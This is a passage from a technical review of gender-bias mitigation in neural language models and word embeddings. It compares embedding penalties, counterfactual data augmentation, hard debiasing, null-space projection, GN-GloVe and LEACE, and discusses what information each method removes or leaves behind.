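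These swings probably arise because the models rely on a few stock replies. Liu and colleagues report that the number of different words in the unpenalised Reddit model's replies is 0.158% of the total word count. If replies averaged ten words, the model used only about 130 different words in its replies to 8,289 test messages. The offence rate can therefore jump by many points if the classifier labels a single common reply offensive. Stock replies could also explain why the penalised model produced 0.402 career words per reply on Reddit but 0.0005 on Twitter, a difference that is hard to explain unless one stock phrase contains a career word.

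The team expected the penalty to harm the quality of the replies, and tested this on ordinary messages. They measured relevance with BLEU, which compares a reply with the one a person wrote by counting the single words (BLEU-1), word pairs (BLEU-2) and three-word runs (BLEU-3) they share. They measured diversity with Distinct-1 and Distinct-2, the shares of different words and different word pairs. All the figures are percentages, and higher is better.

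| Collection | Model | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-3 | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | No penalty | 7.40 | 2.11 | 1.00 | 0.760 | 2.904 |
| | Pair-distance penalty | 6.90 | 2.17 | 1.03 | 0.516 | 1.911 |
| | Debiased-Chat | 7.65 | 2.01 | 0.87 | 0.961 | 3.459 |
| Reddit | No penalty | 11.92 | 2.74 | 0.82 | 0.158 | 0.514 |
| | Pair-distance penalty | 12.04 | 2.83 | 0.83 | 0.227 | 0.834 |
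| | Debiased-Chat | 12.79 | 2.95 | 0.94 | 0.344 | 0.923 |

On Twitter, the penalty cut both diversity scores by about a third and lowered BLEU-1, while BLEU-2 and BLEU-3 rose slightly. On Reddit, all five scores improved. The claim that the penalty damages quality therefore holds for diversity on Twitter, but the Reddit scores don't support it. These scores are also a poor test of what merging does. They don't compare the replies to two versions of the same message, so a model could score well even if it couldn't distinguish a man from a woman.

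### What merging erases

In one of the team's examples, the message is that a poor boy is sick, and the penalised model replies, "I don't think she is. I just don't think she is." It gives the same reply when the message is about a girl. The encoder can no longer pass on the child's gender, but the decoder still has to write a pronoun.

This reply is also a clue to which vectors had merged. By default, ParlAI keeps separate embeddings for the encoder, the decoder and the output layer. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they changed this or which embeddings they penalised. If the output embeddings of *he* and *she* had merged too, only the constants added to their scores could have decided between them. If those two embeddings had stayed different, the decoder could prefer *she* in some replies and *he* in others, but the choice couldn't depend on the gendered words in the message.

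The lost information goes beyond pronouns. *My mother left my father* and *My father left my mother* differ only in the order of two paired words. If those words have the same vector, the sentences are identical to the encoder, and the chatbot can't distinguish who left whom. Gendered words often distinguish two people in a story, and a model needs them for this even when gender is irrelevant. Liu and colleagues also mention the risk that a model which gives both genders the same reply will write "he gave birth to a baby".

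Their alternative, Debiased-Chat, is meant to keep such information and remove only the stereotypes. The team first collected messages and replies that each contain words of only one gender, then removed any that were offensive, strongly emotional or contained career or family words. They treat the remaining gender cues, such as *actress*, as legitimate. On this collection they train a network to compress each text into two vectors and then reconstruct it. Two classifiers predict the text's gender, one from each vector. Training rewards the network when the first classifier succeeds and the second fails, so that legitimate cues collect in the first vector. The chatbot then trains against a similar pair of classifiers. Its replies should reveal the right gender through the first vector but not through the second, which would also contain any stereotypes. On both collections, the offence rates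 for replies to male and female messages were within half a percentage point of each other and lower than without debiasing, and the replies were the most diverse of all the models'. On Twitter, however, male messages still got significantly more positive replies (3.3% against 2.9%).

The separation is imperfect. On Twitter, a classifier could still guess the gender correctly from the second vector 68% of the time. The team calls this only slightly better than chance, but if the test texts were half male and half female, a good deal of gender information remained. Training also continued until the model passed a fairness test of the same type as the final one, which makes a good result on that test more likely. What counts as a stereotype also depends on the filter, and Liu and colleagues count *handsome* and *beautiful* as legitimate gender cues. Debiased-Chat replied "He is a very handsome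 man" to the message about the sick boy, and said twice that "she is a beautiful woman" in reply to the one about the sick girl. Both replies get the gender right, but neither is a sensible answer to news of a sick child.

### Equal treatment and acceptable treatment

Liu and colleagues define a chatbot as fair if its replies to male and female messages have the same average on a chosen score. This definition depends only on the difference between the two averages, not on how high they are. A chatbot that answered every message with the same insult would therefore meet it, and the penalised Reddit model counts as fair on offensiveness even though nearly half its replies are offensive.

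Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Queens are Powerful too*, report the overall rate of offensive replies. For dialogues between characters in a fantasy game, they combined CDA with newly written dialogues and a control over how many gendered words a reply contains. A classifier marked 14.25% of the original model's replies as offensive and 10.37% of the combined model's, compared with 13.0% of the replies written by people. Human judges found the new replies just as engaging and had more trouble guessing the speaker's gender from them. Dinan and colleagues count that difficulty as a success, whereas Debiased-Chat is designed to make the gender recognisable. But an overall offence rate can hide a gap between the genders, so an evaluation needs to report both the rate and the gap.

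Whether a model treats groups equally also depends on what is scored. Sicilia and Alikhani (2023), in *Learning to Generate Equitable Text in Dialogue from Biased Training Data*, point out that some language, such as pronouns, has to differ between groups. They suggest counting errors in the use of gendered words, such as a female word in a conversation that is not about a woman, and requiring equal error rates across groups. The boy's and girl's replies score the same for offensiveness, but "I don't think she is" is an error for the boy and correct for the girl, so their error rates differ as much as possible.

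One weakness of their example score is that it also counts a missing female word as an error. "I'm so sorry" would be wrong for the girl and right for the boy, although it is a better reply than any that the penalised model or Debiased-Chat gave. Requiring equal error rates also doesn't limit how high those rates can be, so a chatbot that got everyone's gender wrong would meet the requirement.

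## Cutting gender out of LSTM embeddings instead of penalising it

Under a projection penalty, a neutral word keeps some gender information as long as that information helps prediction. Deleting the gender component prevents this, so it gives a rough idea of what a penalty with a very large λ could achieve and what harm it might do. Two studies tried deletion on LSTM language models. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu et al., 2018) compared it with CDA. *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet et al., 2022) tracked gender information through the training of an LSTM and then deleted it one direction at a time.

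### How CDA works

Lu and colleagues make the swapped copy of the training text by replacing each gendered word with its partner from a hand-picked list. The correct answer for each example stays the same. In coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person, a program should link *doctor* to *he* in the original sentence and to *she* in the copy. Training a language model requires no such answers, because its target is the next word in each version.

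Suppose a text contains 300 sentences that begin *He is a*, nine of which continue with *doctor*, and 100 that begin *She is a*, one of which continues with *doctor*. The probability of *doctor* is then 3% after *He is a* and 1% after *She is a*, so the log ratio is 1.10. The gender-swapped copy adds 100 *He is a* sentences, one with *doctor*, and 300 *She is a* sentences, nine with *doctor*. In the combined text, *doctor* follows each opening 10 times in 400, so the log ratio is zero.

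CDA turns *My sister said that she* into *My brother said that he*, so the pronoun still agrees with the noun. The equalising loss, by contrast, pushes the model towards uncertainty about gender in every context.

Swapping every listed word also turns *Queen Elizabeth* into *King Elizabeth*. Lu and colleagues therefore tested a "grammatical" version alongside this "naive" one. The grammatical version leaves a gendered word alone if it refers to the same person as a proper noun, and uses parts of speech to decide whether *her* should become *him* or *his*. In the coreference data, human annotations supply this information. WikiText-2 is plain text, and Lu and colleagues do not explain how they applied the rules to it.

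### The language-model results

The language model has two layers of 1,500 LSTM cells and learns its 1,500-dimensional embeddings from scratch. Lu and colleagues' bias score uses openings such as *He is a* and *The man is a*. It resembles Qian and colleagues' template bias given gender, except that Lu and colleagues averaged each occupation's log ratio over the openings before taking the absolute value.

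To delete gender information, they applied the hard debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to the vectors of gender-neutral words. They could do this only after training, because the embeddings started as random numbers with no gender information to delete.

| Version | Occupation bias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.054 | 83.39 |
| Hard debiasing after training | 0.015 | 1128.15 |
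| CDA, grammatical | 0.029 | 84.03 |
| CDA, naive | 0.008 | 83.63 |

There was little bias to begin with, since a score of 0.054 means a typical occupation was about 5.5% more likely after one gender than the other. Naive CDA cut the score by 85% and grammatical CDA by 46%, and neither raised perplexity by as much as the 1.0 that Melis and colleagues treat as a reliable difference. The test favours naive CDA because both swap words in the same way. Grammatical CDA may also have left much of the bias in place because so many gendered words in Wikipedia refer to named people. Only about 7,579 of the 36,718 sentences contain a gendered word, and Lu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the gap between the two versions could be partly chance.

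Hard debiasing badly damaged the model. Perplexity rose 13.5-fold, which means that the true next word received, on (geometric) average, less than a thirteenth of its former probability. The 72% fall in bias is therefore poor evidence that the stereotypes had gone, since a model that ignored the opening of the sentence would have a bias score of zero. The procedure also leaves the vectors of *he* and *she* unchanged, and the pronoun is the only word that differs between the two versions of each sentence, so general breakdown seems the more likely reason for the fall.

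Lu and colleagues attribute the damage to the later layers, which training had fitted too closely to the final embeddings. This is probably part of the cause, but van der Wal and colleagues later deleted up to three directions from a trained LSTM with little harm. Hard debiasing may also do damage by rescaling every neutral vector to length 1. The rescaling may not matter for fixed embeddings if a program compares only the angles between them. But in a language model, shrinking a vector from length 5 to length 1 makes the first layer's input a fifth as large. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they kept the rescaling step. Repeating the experiment with the original lengths restored would show how much of the damage came from rescaling.

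### Deleting before or after training

Lu and colleagues could vary the timing in a coreference model whose embeddings start from word2vec and then change during training. Accuracy is measured by an F1 score, which combines the share of true links the model finds with the share of its predicted links that are correct. The signed bias is positive when the model favours men.

| Treatment | Accuracy | Bias | Signed bias |
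|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.10 | 2.95 | 2.74 |
| Hard debiasing before training | 68.82 | 2.50 | 2.24 |
| Hard debiasing after training | 66.04 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Hard debiasing before and after | 66.54 | 1.38 | −0.54 |
| CDA | 69.02 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| CDA, then hard debiasing | 66.12 | 2.03 | −2.03 |

Debiasing the vectors before training cut bias by only 15%. Training evidently put much of the gender information back, because debiasing them again at the end still had a large effect. In another coreference model, which keeps its embeddings fixed, debiasing before training cut bias by 32% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Training could not change those vectors back, and the network learned to work with them as altered.

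Debiasing after training leaves no chance to relearn the bias, but the rest of the network can't adapt either, and accuracy fell by three points. When applied after CDA, it even created a bias in favour of women, because CDA had already brought the signed bias close to zero and deleting a direction that the network was still using pushed it past zero.

A penalty during training should avoid both problems, because it keeps acting on the vectors while the other weights adjust. This is an inference from the two coreference models, which also differ in design, but it fits the small changes in perplexity that Bordia and Bowman found.

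Lu and colleagues also measured bias repeatedly during training. In both the language model and a coreference model, bias grew as the loss fell. With naive CDA, the language model's bias grew briefly and then stayed close to zero.

Much larger models show the same early growth. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). In OLMo 2 1B, a transformer with a billion parameters, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most steeply in the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pre-training, and then changed little. From step 2,000 onwards, the model's preferences also correlated with how often the relevant words occurred together in its training text. Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model learns stereotypes as part of learning which words go together. If so, training on the ordinary loss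 keeps reinforcing them, and we shouldn't expect a single deletion at the start to last.

### How an LSTM came to represent gender

Van der Wal and colleagues trained an LSTM three times on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia, starting from different random values each time. Each run lasted 40 epochs, or passes through the text. They tied the input and output embeddings, so there was only one set of vectors to study.

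At each checkpoint they trained a linear classifier to tell female from male words, using the embeddings of 82 pairs such as *son* and *daughter*. The classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and compares the sum with a threshold. On words it had not seen, it reached about 85% accuracy by the end of the first epoch and 93% after three. A classifier that used just one of the numbers, which they call the gender unit, eventually reached about 90%.

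They divide the process into three phases:

- **Formation**, the first 30% of the first epoch. The most informative unit keeps changing, and none of the early candidates is the final one.
- **Consolidation**, up to about the third epoch. The gender unit is now settled, and gender information gradually moves into it. During the second epoch, this one unit becomes a better guide to gender than all the others together.
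- **Specialisation**, the rest of training. The model strengthens the pattern it has formed.

Weight tying may help explain why so much information ended up in one unit. Each number in an output embedding multiplies one entry of the hidden state, and each entry has its own memory cell and gates. A cell that stores the gender of the person under discussion can therefore make *she* and *her* more likely through a single number in each word's embedding. Untied input embeddings have no such link to individual cells, since the first layer mixes all their numbers. Bordia and Bowman's input embeddings were probably untied, so the gender information in them may have been less concentrated. Van der Wal and colleagues did not train an untied model for comparison.

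A Dutch transformer had no gender unit. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a BERT model, which predicts missing words, on Dutch books and repeated much of the analysis. The best single unit gave 77% accuracy, all the units together gave about 92%, and leaving out the best one made almost no difference. However, these results come from last-layer vectors, which depend on the whole sentence, so they do not show how a transformer's input embeddings store gender.

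Both studies found that the models encoded female and male words differently. In the English LSTM, the gender unit mainly separated female words from everything else, while the other units mainly identified male words. In the Dutch model, too, female information was concentrated in fewer units than male information. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this with earlier work in which language models treated the masculine as the default and predicted a female word only after explicit evidence. These findings do not quite fit the assumption in Bolukbasi and colleagues' method that female and male lie at opposite ends of a single gender direction.

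### Iterative null-space projection

To delete gender from these embeddings, van der Wal and colleagues used a method from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), *Null It Out*. The null space of a linear classifier is the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. The method moves every vector into that space and then looks for another classifier that still works:

1. Label a set of words as female or male.
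2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the vector. Its weights form a direction w.
3. Subtract from every word's vector x the part that lies along w.
4. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

The third step uses the formula

x_new = x − ((x · w) / (w · w)) w

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (1, 0.5), then w · w and x · w both equal 1, and the new vector is (1, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3). Its dot product with w is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, so the old classifier can no longer place the word on either side.

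Each round removes one dimension, as the neutralising step of hard debiasing does, except that the direction comes from a classifier, the vectors are not rescaled afterwards, and *he* and *she* also lose their component along w. One round is rarely enough, because a classifier uses only one direction and others may also help to predict gender. Every new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so later rounds do not undo earlier deletions.

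Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe vectors, using words that lean strongly towards *he* or *she*. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but did no better than chance (49.3%) after 35 rounds. A small neural network, which can combine the numbers in a vector in more complicated ways, still got 85% right.

They also compared ten directions found by the method with ten taken from word pairs such as *woman* and *man*. A linear classifier was right 54.4% of the time after they deleted the learned directions, and 80.7% after they deleted the pair differences. The choice of directions therefore matters as well as their number. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as many rounds do, and disturbs the other relations between words less. The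 repeated method, however, gave better results on WEAT, the association test that Kresin and colleagues also used.

### Three rounds help, later rounds do damage

Van der Wal and colleagues applied ten rounds to their LSTM after epoch 1 and, separately, after epoch 40. They measured the effect with 276 sentence templates, such as *A man is playing the guitar*. For each occupation they compared the model's last hidden state for *A janitor is playing the guitar* with the states for the *man* and *woman* versions. The bias score is

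bias(o) = average over templates of [similarity(o, man) − similarity(o, woman)]

where similarity is the cosine between two hidden states. A positive score means that the model represents a sentence about a janitor more like one about a man.

At epoch 40, three rounds of deletion greatly reduced the average bias and hardly changed perplexity. Perplexity began to worsen at the fourth round and worsened further from the fifth onwards. Deletion was much less effective at epoch 1, where the model was less biased than at epoch 40 before deletion but more biased after it. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the difference to the gender unit, since information concentrated in one place is easier to remove without losing anything else.

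After the first round, female bias fell sharply for *receptionist*, *nurse*, *librarian* and *therapist*, but male bias unexpectedly rose for *mechanic*, *engineer*, *scientist* and *architect*. Both biases fell clearly only after a few more rounds. This fits the asymmetry, because the first round mostly removes the information that identifies female words.

The rise in male bias may partly reflect how the score works. After a round of deletion, every word's component along the old gender direction is zero, so any remaining bias must be measured along a newly fitted direction, and scores along two different directions are hard to compare. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute a slight rise after the sixth round to noise, because by then there was hardly any gender direction left to find. In the sentence test, the first round reduced male bias more than female bias, and they say they have no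 satisfying explanation for this. With only four occupations on each side, one or two words could strongly affect the result.

A more serious problem is that the sentence test can't distinguish removing stereotypes from removing gender itself. The deletion changes *man* and *woman* as well as *nurse*. If the *man* and *woman* sentences end up with almost the same hidden state, every occupation is equally similar to both, however stereotyped its own vector is. The pair-distance penalty produced perfect ties in a similar way. Perplexity would hardly reflect the missing gender information, as with Qian and colleagues' equalising loss. Checking whether the edited LSTM still gave *she* a higher probability than *he* after *My sister said that* would have shown whether gender itself had disappeared.

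### When a penalty should act, and on how many directions

Neither study tested a penalty, but Lu and colleagues' coreference results suggest that one should stay on until training ends, because a model can relearn what it has lost. A penalty that stopped early could also miss rarer words, since Van der Wal and colleagues' model developed a female bias later for *receptionist*, which occurs 66 times in the text, than for *nurse*, which occurs 783 times.

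The best time to start is less clear. Early in training, a penalty has no settled gender direction to act on. In van der Wal and colleagues' LSTM, this stage lasted for about 27 million words of text. If its length depends on the amount of text, it would have covered roughly the first 30 of Bordia and Bowman's 750 passes over the Penn Treebank, so an early start would have wasted little of their training.

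Deletion worked much better at epoch 40, but the rest of the network has learned to rely on the information by then, and a penalty introduced that late would have to undo this. A penalty might also change the phases. If it acts on the main direction from early on, training may store gender in other directions, and the information may never become concentrated. A simple test would be to train the same model several times, starting the penalty at a different epoch each time.

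Penalising only the first gender direction might reduce female stereotypes but leave male ones in place. Three directions would be a reasonable minimum for a model like van der Wal and colleagues'. Bordia and Bowman's rule of covering half the variation may select only two. It also derives them from differences between paired words, which worked worse than learned directions in Ravfogel and colleagues' comparison.

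The projection penalty might cover more directions than null-space projection for the same damage, because it leaves *he* and *she* alone and lets the other weights adapt, whereas null-space projection changes every word in a finished model. The damage after the fourth round of null-space projection therefore doesn't limit how many directions a penalty can cover. Anyone testing this should report female-leaning and male-leaning occupations separately, because an average over both could hide opposite changes.

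### Does bias in the embeddings predict behaviour?

A penalty on embeddings is useful only if it changes what the model does. At epoch 40, van der Wal and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between an occupation's bias in the embeddings and its bias in the sentence test. With 54 occupations, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.75. So the embedding of *nurse* is a fair guide to how the model represents a sentence about a nurse. But the sentence test uses the model's hidden states rather than the words it predicts, so it is only one step closer to behaviour than the embeddings are.

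Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found no reliable link between measured bias in word embeddings and bias in the models that use them. They made English and Spanish embeddings more or less biased, trained hundreds of coreference and hate-speech models on them, and compared the embeddings' WEAT scores with the gaps in the models' performance between groups. The correlation was moderately positive for coreference with word2vec embeddings. There was no correlation for coreference with fastText, which builds word vectors partly from fragments of words, and some of the hate-speech correlations were negative.

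The two findings are compatible because Van der Wal and colleagues compared occupations within one model, while Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared models with one another. *Nurse* can be more female than *engineer* in both a model's embeddings and its output, even if lowering the embedding scores does not change the output. The comparison between models is the relevant one for judging a penalty. Van der Wal and colleagues' own data give some support to the sceptical view, since average embedding bias kept rising after the middle of the first epoch while average bias in the sentence test stayed level.

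Mismatched tests partly explain the missing correlation. Some of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' WEAT scores concerned school subjects, while the coreference test concerned occupations. Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the analysis in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* with word lists taken from the behavioural tests, and found moderate to high correlations for some tests and little or none for others. Neither study establishes whether WEAT scores predict behaviour under a projection penalty. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out methods that remove a gender subspace because they expected these to improve WEAT scores without changing behaviour.

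Newer work on large language models reports stronger links, though not for embeddings. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of at least 0.94 between occupations' gender bias before and after prompting in all four models tested. Both measurements come from the models' output, so they show that a bias persists when the instructions change, but not where in the network it comes from.

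Deletion experiments give more direct evidence of cause and effect. Ravfogel and colleagues used null-space projection on BERT's representations of short biographies, from which a classifier predicted each person's profession. The typical gap between women and men in the rate of correct predictions fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), several large models chose job applicants for interview, and interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. Neutralising race and gender directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, usually reduced the difference to below 1%. Both interventions act much later in the network than a penalty on input embeddings, and the layers after them can recover the removed information only if other directions still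 encode it.

A model may also contain a bias that a particular test of its behaviour misses. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction in the activations of three models that tracks how expert a user appears to be. Mentioning the user's gender or race could shift a model's activations along this direction even when the reading level of its answers hardly changed. The gender differences were small and varied between models, but the direction did affect decisions in a hiring task. Pushing the smallest model's activations along it raised the share of applicants the model would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%.

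## What a small gender projection leaves behind

The projection penalty treats a neutral word as free of gender once its vector has no component in the gender subspace. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that this definition is too narrow, because a word's neighbours can still reveal its old stereotype. They tested two methods that rely on the definition: the hard debiasing of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and GN-GloVe, which penalised gender during training a year before Bordia and Bowman did.

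### GN-GloVe: an earlier penalty during training

GloVe learns word vectors from a table of counts X, in which X_ij is the number of times that word j occurs near word i. Each word has one vector w as the centre of a passage and another, w̃, as a neighbour. Training adjusts them until w_i · w̃_j, plus a constant for each word, is close to log X_ij. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, split each vector into two parts:

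w = [w_a ; w_g]

The part w_g is a single number reserved for gender, and w_a is the rest of the vector. Two extra terms join GloVe's own loss, J_G:

J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E

J_D pushes gender into the reserved number. In the main version, it is minus the absolute difference between the sum of w_g over male words and the sum over female words. The loss therefore falls as the two groups move apart, within limits of −1 and 1. J_E keeps gender out of the rest of the vector:

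J_E = Σ_w (v · w_a)²

Here w runs over the neutral words, and v is the average difference between the w_a parts of paired male and female words. This is the projection penalty with a single gender direction.

Zhao and colleagues specify two details that Bordia and Bowman do not. They sort the vocabulary into male, female and neutral words by dictionary definition, and they recompute v at the start of each pass, treating it as a constant in between. But they don't scale v to length 1. As gender information moves into w_g, *he* and *she* may differ less in w_a. This would shorten v and lower the penalty, even if the vectors for *nurse* and *doctor* didn't change.

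With both weights at 0.8, GN-GloVe's occupation words had an average projection of 0.052 onto the *he*–*she* direction, compared with 0.080 for ordinary GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. The GN-GloVe figure probably includes the reserved number, in which *doctor* and *housekeeper* still lean towards different genders by design.

Another test measured which of four word pairs best matched the relation between *he* and *she*. With GN-GloVe, the best match was a pair that differs in gender by definition, such as *waiter* and *waitress*, in 97.7% of 440 cases, and a stereotyped pair, such as *doctor* and *nurse*, in 1.4%. The figures for ordinary GloVe were 80.2% and 10.9%. However, GN-GloVe's training had used 20 of the 22 definitional pairs. In the 40 cases built from the other two, the figures were 75% and 15% for GN-GloVe, and 57.5% and 20% for ordinary GloVe. GN-GloVe otherwise performed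 about as well as ordinary GloVe, with most word-similarity scores slightly higher and analogy scores about two points lower.

### Recovering the old stereotypes

Gonen and Goldberg first removed gendered words such as *mother* and *queen* from the vocabulary, which left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. They labelled the remaining words as male or female by their projection onto the *he*–*she* direction in the original vectors. They then checked how well the debiased vectors still revealed these labels:

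- **Clustering.** They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words. An algorithm called k-means, which groups nearby vectors and never sees the labels, sorted them into two clusters.
- **Classification.** They took the 2,500 most biased words of each gender, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of these 5,000 words and tested it on the other 4,000.
- **Neighbours.** For each word, they calculated the share of male-labelled words among its nearest neighbours and correlated this share with the word's original projection.

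Each cell in the table gives the result before debiasing, then after it. For GN-GloVe, "before" means ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.

| Test | Hard debiasing | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy (%) | 99.9 / 92.5 | 100 / 85.6 |
| Classifier accuracy (%) | 98.25 / 88.88 | 98.65 / 96.53 |
| Neighbour correlation | 0.741 / 0.686 | 0.773 / 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions only | 0.747 / 0.606 | 0.820 / 0.792 |

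Guessing would give 50% accuracy in the first two tests. Hard debiasing removes the gender component of every neutral word, but the classifier still misclassified only one word in nine. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEAT comparisons, including one that tested how male and female first names are associated with career and family words. All three associations remained statistically significant in both sets of vectors.

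Some of the gender information Gonen and Goldberg recovered isn't stereotype. In the hard-debiasing test, the most female words included *petite*, *bra*, *breastfeeding* and *mums*, and the most male ones *rookie*, *burly* and *training camp*. *Mums* is gendered by definition and should not have passed the filter, *breastfeeding* has a factual link to women, and several of the male words come from sport. The clusters therefore partly reflect topics. The professions are a better test of stereotypes. For these words, hard debiasing lowered the neighbour correlation by 19%, and GN-GloVe by only 3%. Gonen and Goldberg do not say whether they dropped GN-GloVe's reserved number before testing. If they kept it, GN-GloVe's vectors would contain some gender information by design.

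### How a word with no projection can reveal its gender

Suppose that embeddings have three numbers and that the first is the gender direction, so B = (1, 0, 0). Four occupations have these vectors:

| Word | Original vector | Without the gender component |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.5, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) |
| receptionist | (−0.4, 0.7, 0.1) | (0, 0.7, 0.1) |
| mechanic | (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) | (0, 0.2, 0.8) |
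| engineer | (0.4, 0.1, 0.7) | (0, 0.1, 0.7) |

Deleting the first number reduces ‖NB‖² from 0.82 to zero, but the cosine between *nurse* and *receptionist* only falls from almost 1 to 0.99. *Nurse* has moved closer to *mechanic* (from 0.08 to 0.47), but *receptionist* is still its nearest neighbour. Anyone who knows that *receptionist* used to lean female can guess that *nurse* did too. A word can also be correctly classed as leaning female if its second number is larger than its third.

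The two words stay close because they share much more than a link with *she*. In a language model, words that are followed by similar text tend to get similar vectors, and a penalty along one direction does not change that. Gonen and Goldberg think these links between neutral words are the greater danger. A program that screens job applications could learn from past decisions to favour words typical of men's CVs, without using *he* or *she*.

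### When no linear classifier can recover gender

K-means with two clusters divides the space by a flat boundary halfway between the cluster centres, so the clustering result for hard debiasing means that a linear classifier could label at least 92.5% of those 1,000 words correctly. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, under cross-entropy or any other convex loss, if and only if the groups have the same mean vector.

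The "if" part holds because a linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on the group's mean vector. With a convex loss, spreading scores around their average can't reduce the expected loss. So if both groups have the same mean, giving every word the same score does at least as well as any other linear classifier.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) achieves this with the smallest possible average change to the vectors:

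r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The method needs no training. For two genders, it removes a single direction.

In the example, removing the gender component leaves a female mean of (0, 0.75, 0.15) and a male mean of (0, 0.15, 0.75), which still differ by (0, 0.6, −0.6). LEACE removes this difference, giving *nurse* and *mechanic* the same vector, (0, 0.5, 0.5), and *receptionist* and *engineer* the same vector, (0, 0.4, 0.4). No classifier can then recover gender from the vectors, but a language model can't use them to distinguish the two words in either pair. The loss is much smaller in real embeddings, which have hundreds of directions, but it still occurs because gender overlaps with the subject matter of the words.

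*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for binary labels. Suppose that gender is statistically associated with a useful label, such as whether a word concerns health care. If a linear classifier can learn nothing about gender from the vectors overall, then either it can learn nothing about health care from them, or it can still learn something about gender among words with the same label. SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE, preserves the linear information about a chosen label, so gender remains detectable among words that share that label. The paper's own version instead equalises the means within each label. A language model has no single label to preserve, because its predictions depend on every kind of meaning.

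LEACE's condition differs from a small ‖NB‖² partly because B comes from differences between defining words such as *he* and *she*, whereas LEACE compares the means of the female-leaning and male-leaning neutral words. In the example, the two comparisons gave different directions.

Second, the means must be exactly equal, because a linear classifier can make up for a smaller gender component with larger weights, as an LSTM's first layer could. Bordia and Bowman's penalty therefore provides no guarantee, even within its own gender subspace, unless it reaches exactly zero.

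LEACE's guarantee covers the data used to fit it and, as He and colleagues point out, does not automatically extend to new data. LEACE also requires labels, so for a model trained from scratch, someone would have to decide which neutral words lean female before the vectors exist, or keep updating the list during training.

Later training can also bring a bias back. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the task of predicting professions from biographies, which Ravfogel and colleagues had used to test null-space projection. The classifier's gender gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the altered representations, the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. A language model trained under a penalty is like the refitted classifier throughout training, because its other weights keep adjusting to the penalised vectors.

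### What a nonlinear network can still recover

A nonlinear network can still recover gender when female-leaning and male-leaning words have the same mean embedding. Suppose that female-leaning words lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and male-leaning words at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, and a trained linear classifier would make the same guess for every word. But a nonlinear network could easily compute gender, because the two numbers have the same sign only for female-leaning words.

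An LSTM layer can do this with two memory cells, because it multiplies its input gate by the candidate content. In the first cell, the gate opens when the first number is positive, and the candidate has the sign of the second number. In the second cell, the gate opens when the first number is negative, and the candidate has the opposite sign to the second number. The new content is then roughly as follows:

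| Input | Gender | First cell | Second cell | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | female | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | female | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | male | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | male | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The next layer only has to add the two cells together. A language model also has a fixed vocabulary, so a large enough network could learn a separate response to each word. The only way to rule that out completely would be to give two words the same vector.

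The output layer can also recover gender, because choosing the highest of several linear scores is not a linear operation. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) use a layout like the one above, where a softmax with one class for each of the four corners predicts the corner, and the corner reveals the gender. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, a two-class classifier can't leak gender in this way. They also linearly erased gender from biographies and trained softmax classifiers with four to eight classes to reveal it, which recovered almost all of it. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions leaked far less. A language model's softmax has a class for every word in the vocabulary, which is ample capacity for such leaks but doesn't show that they occur.

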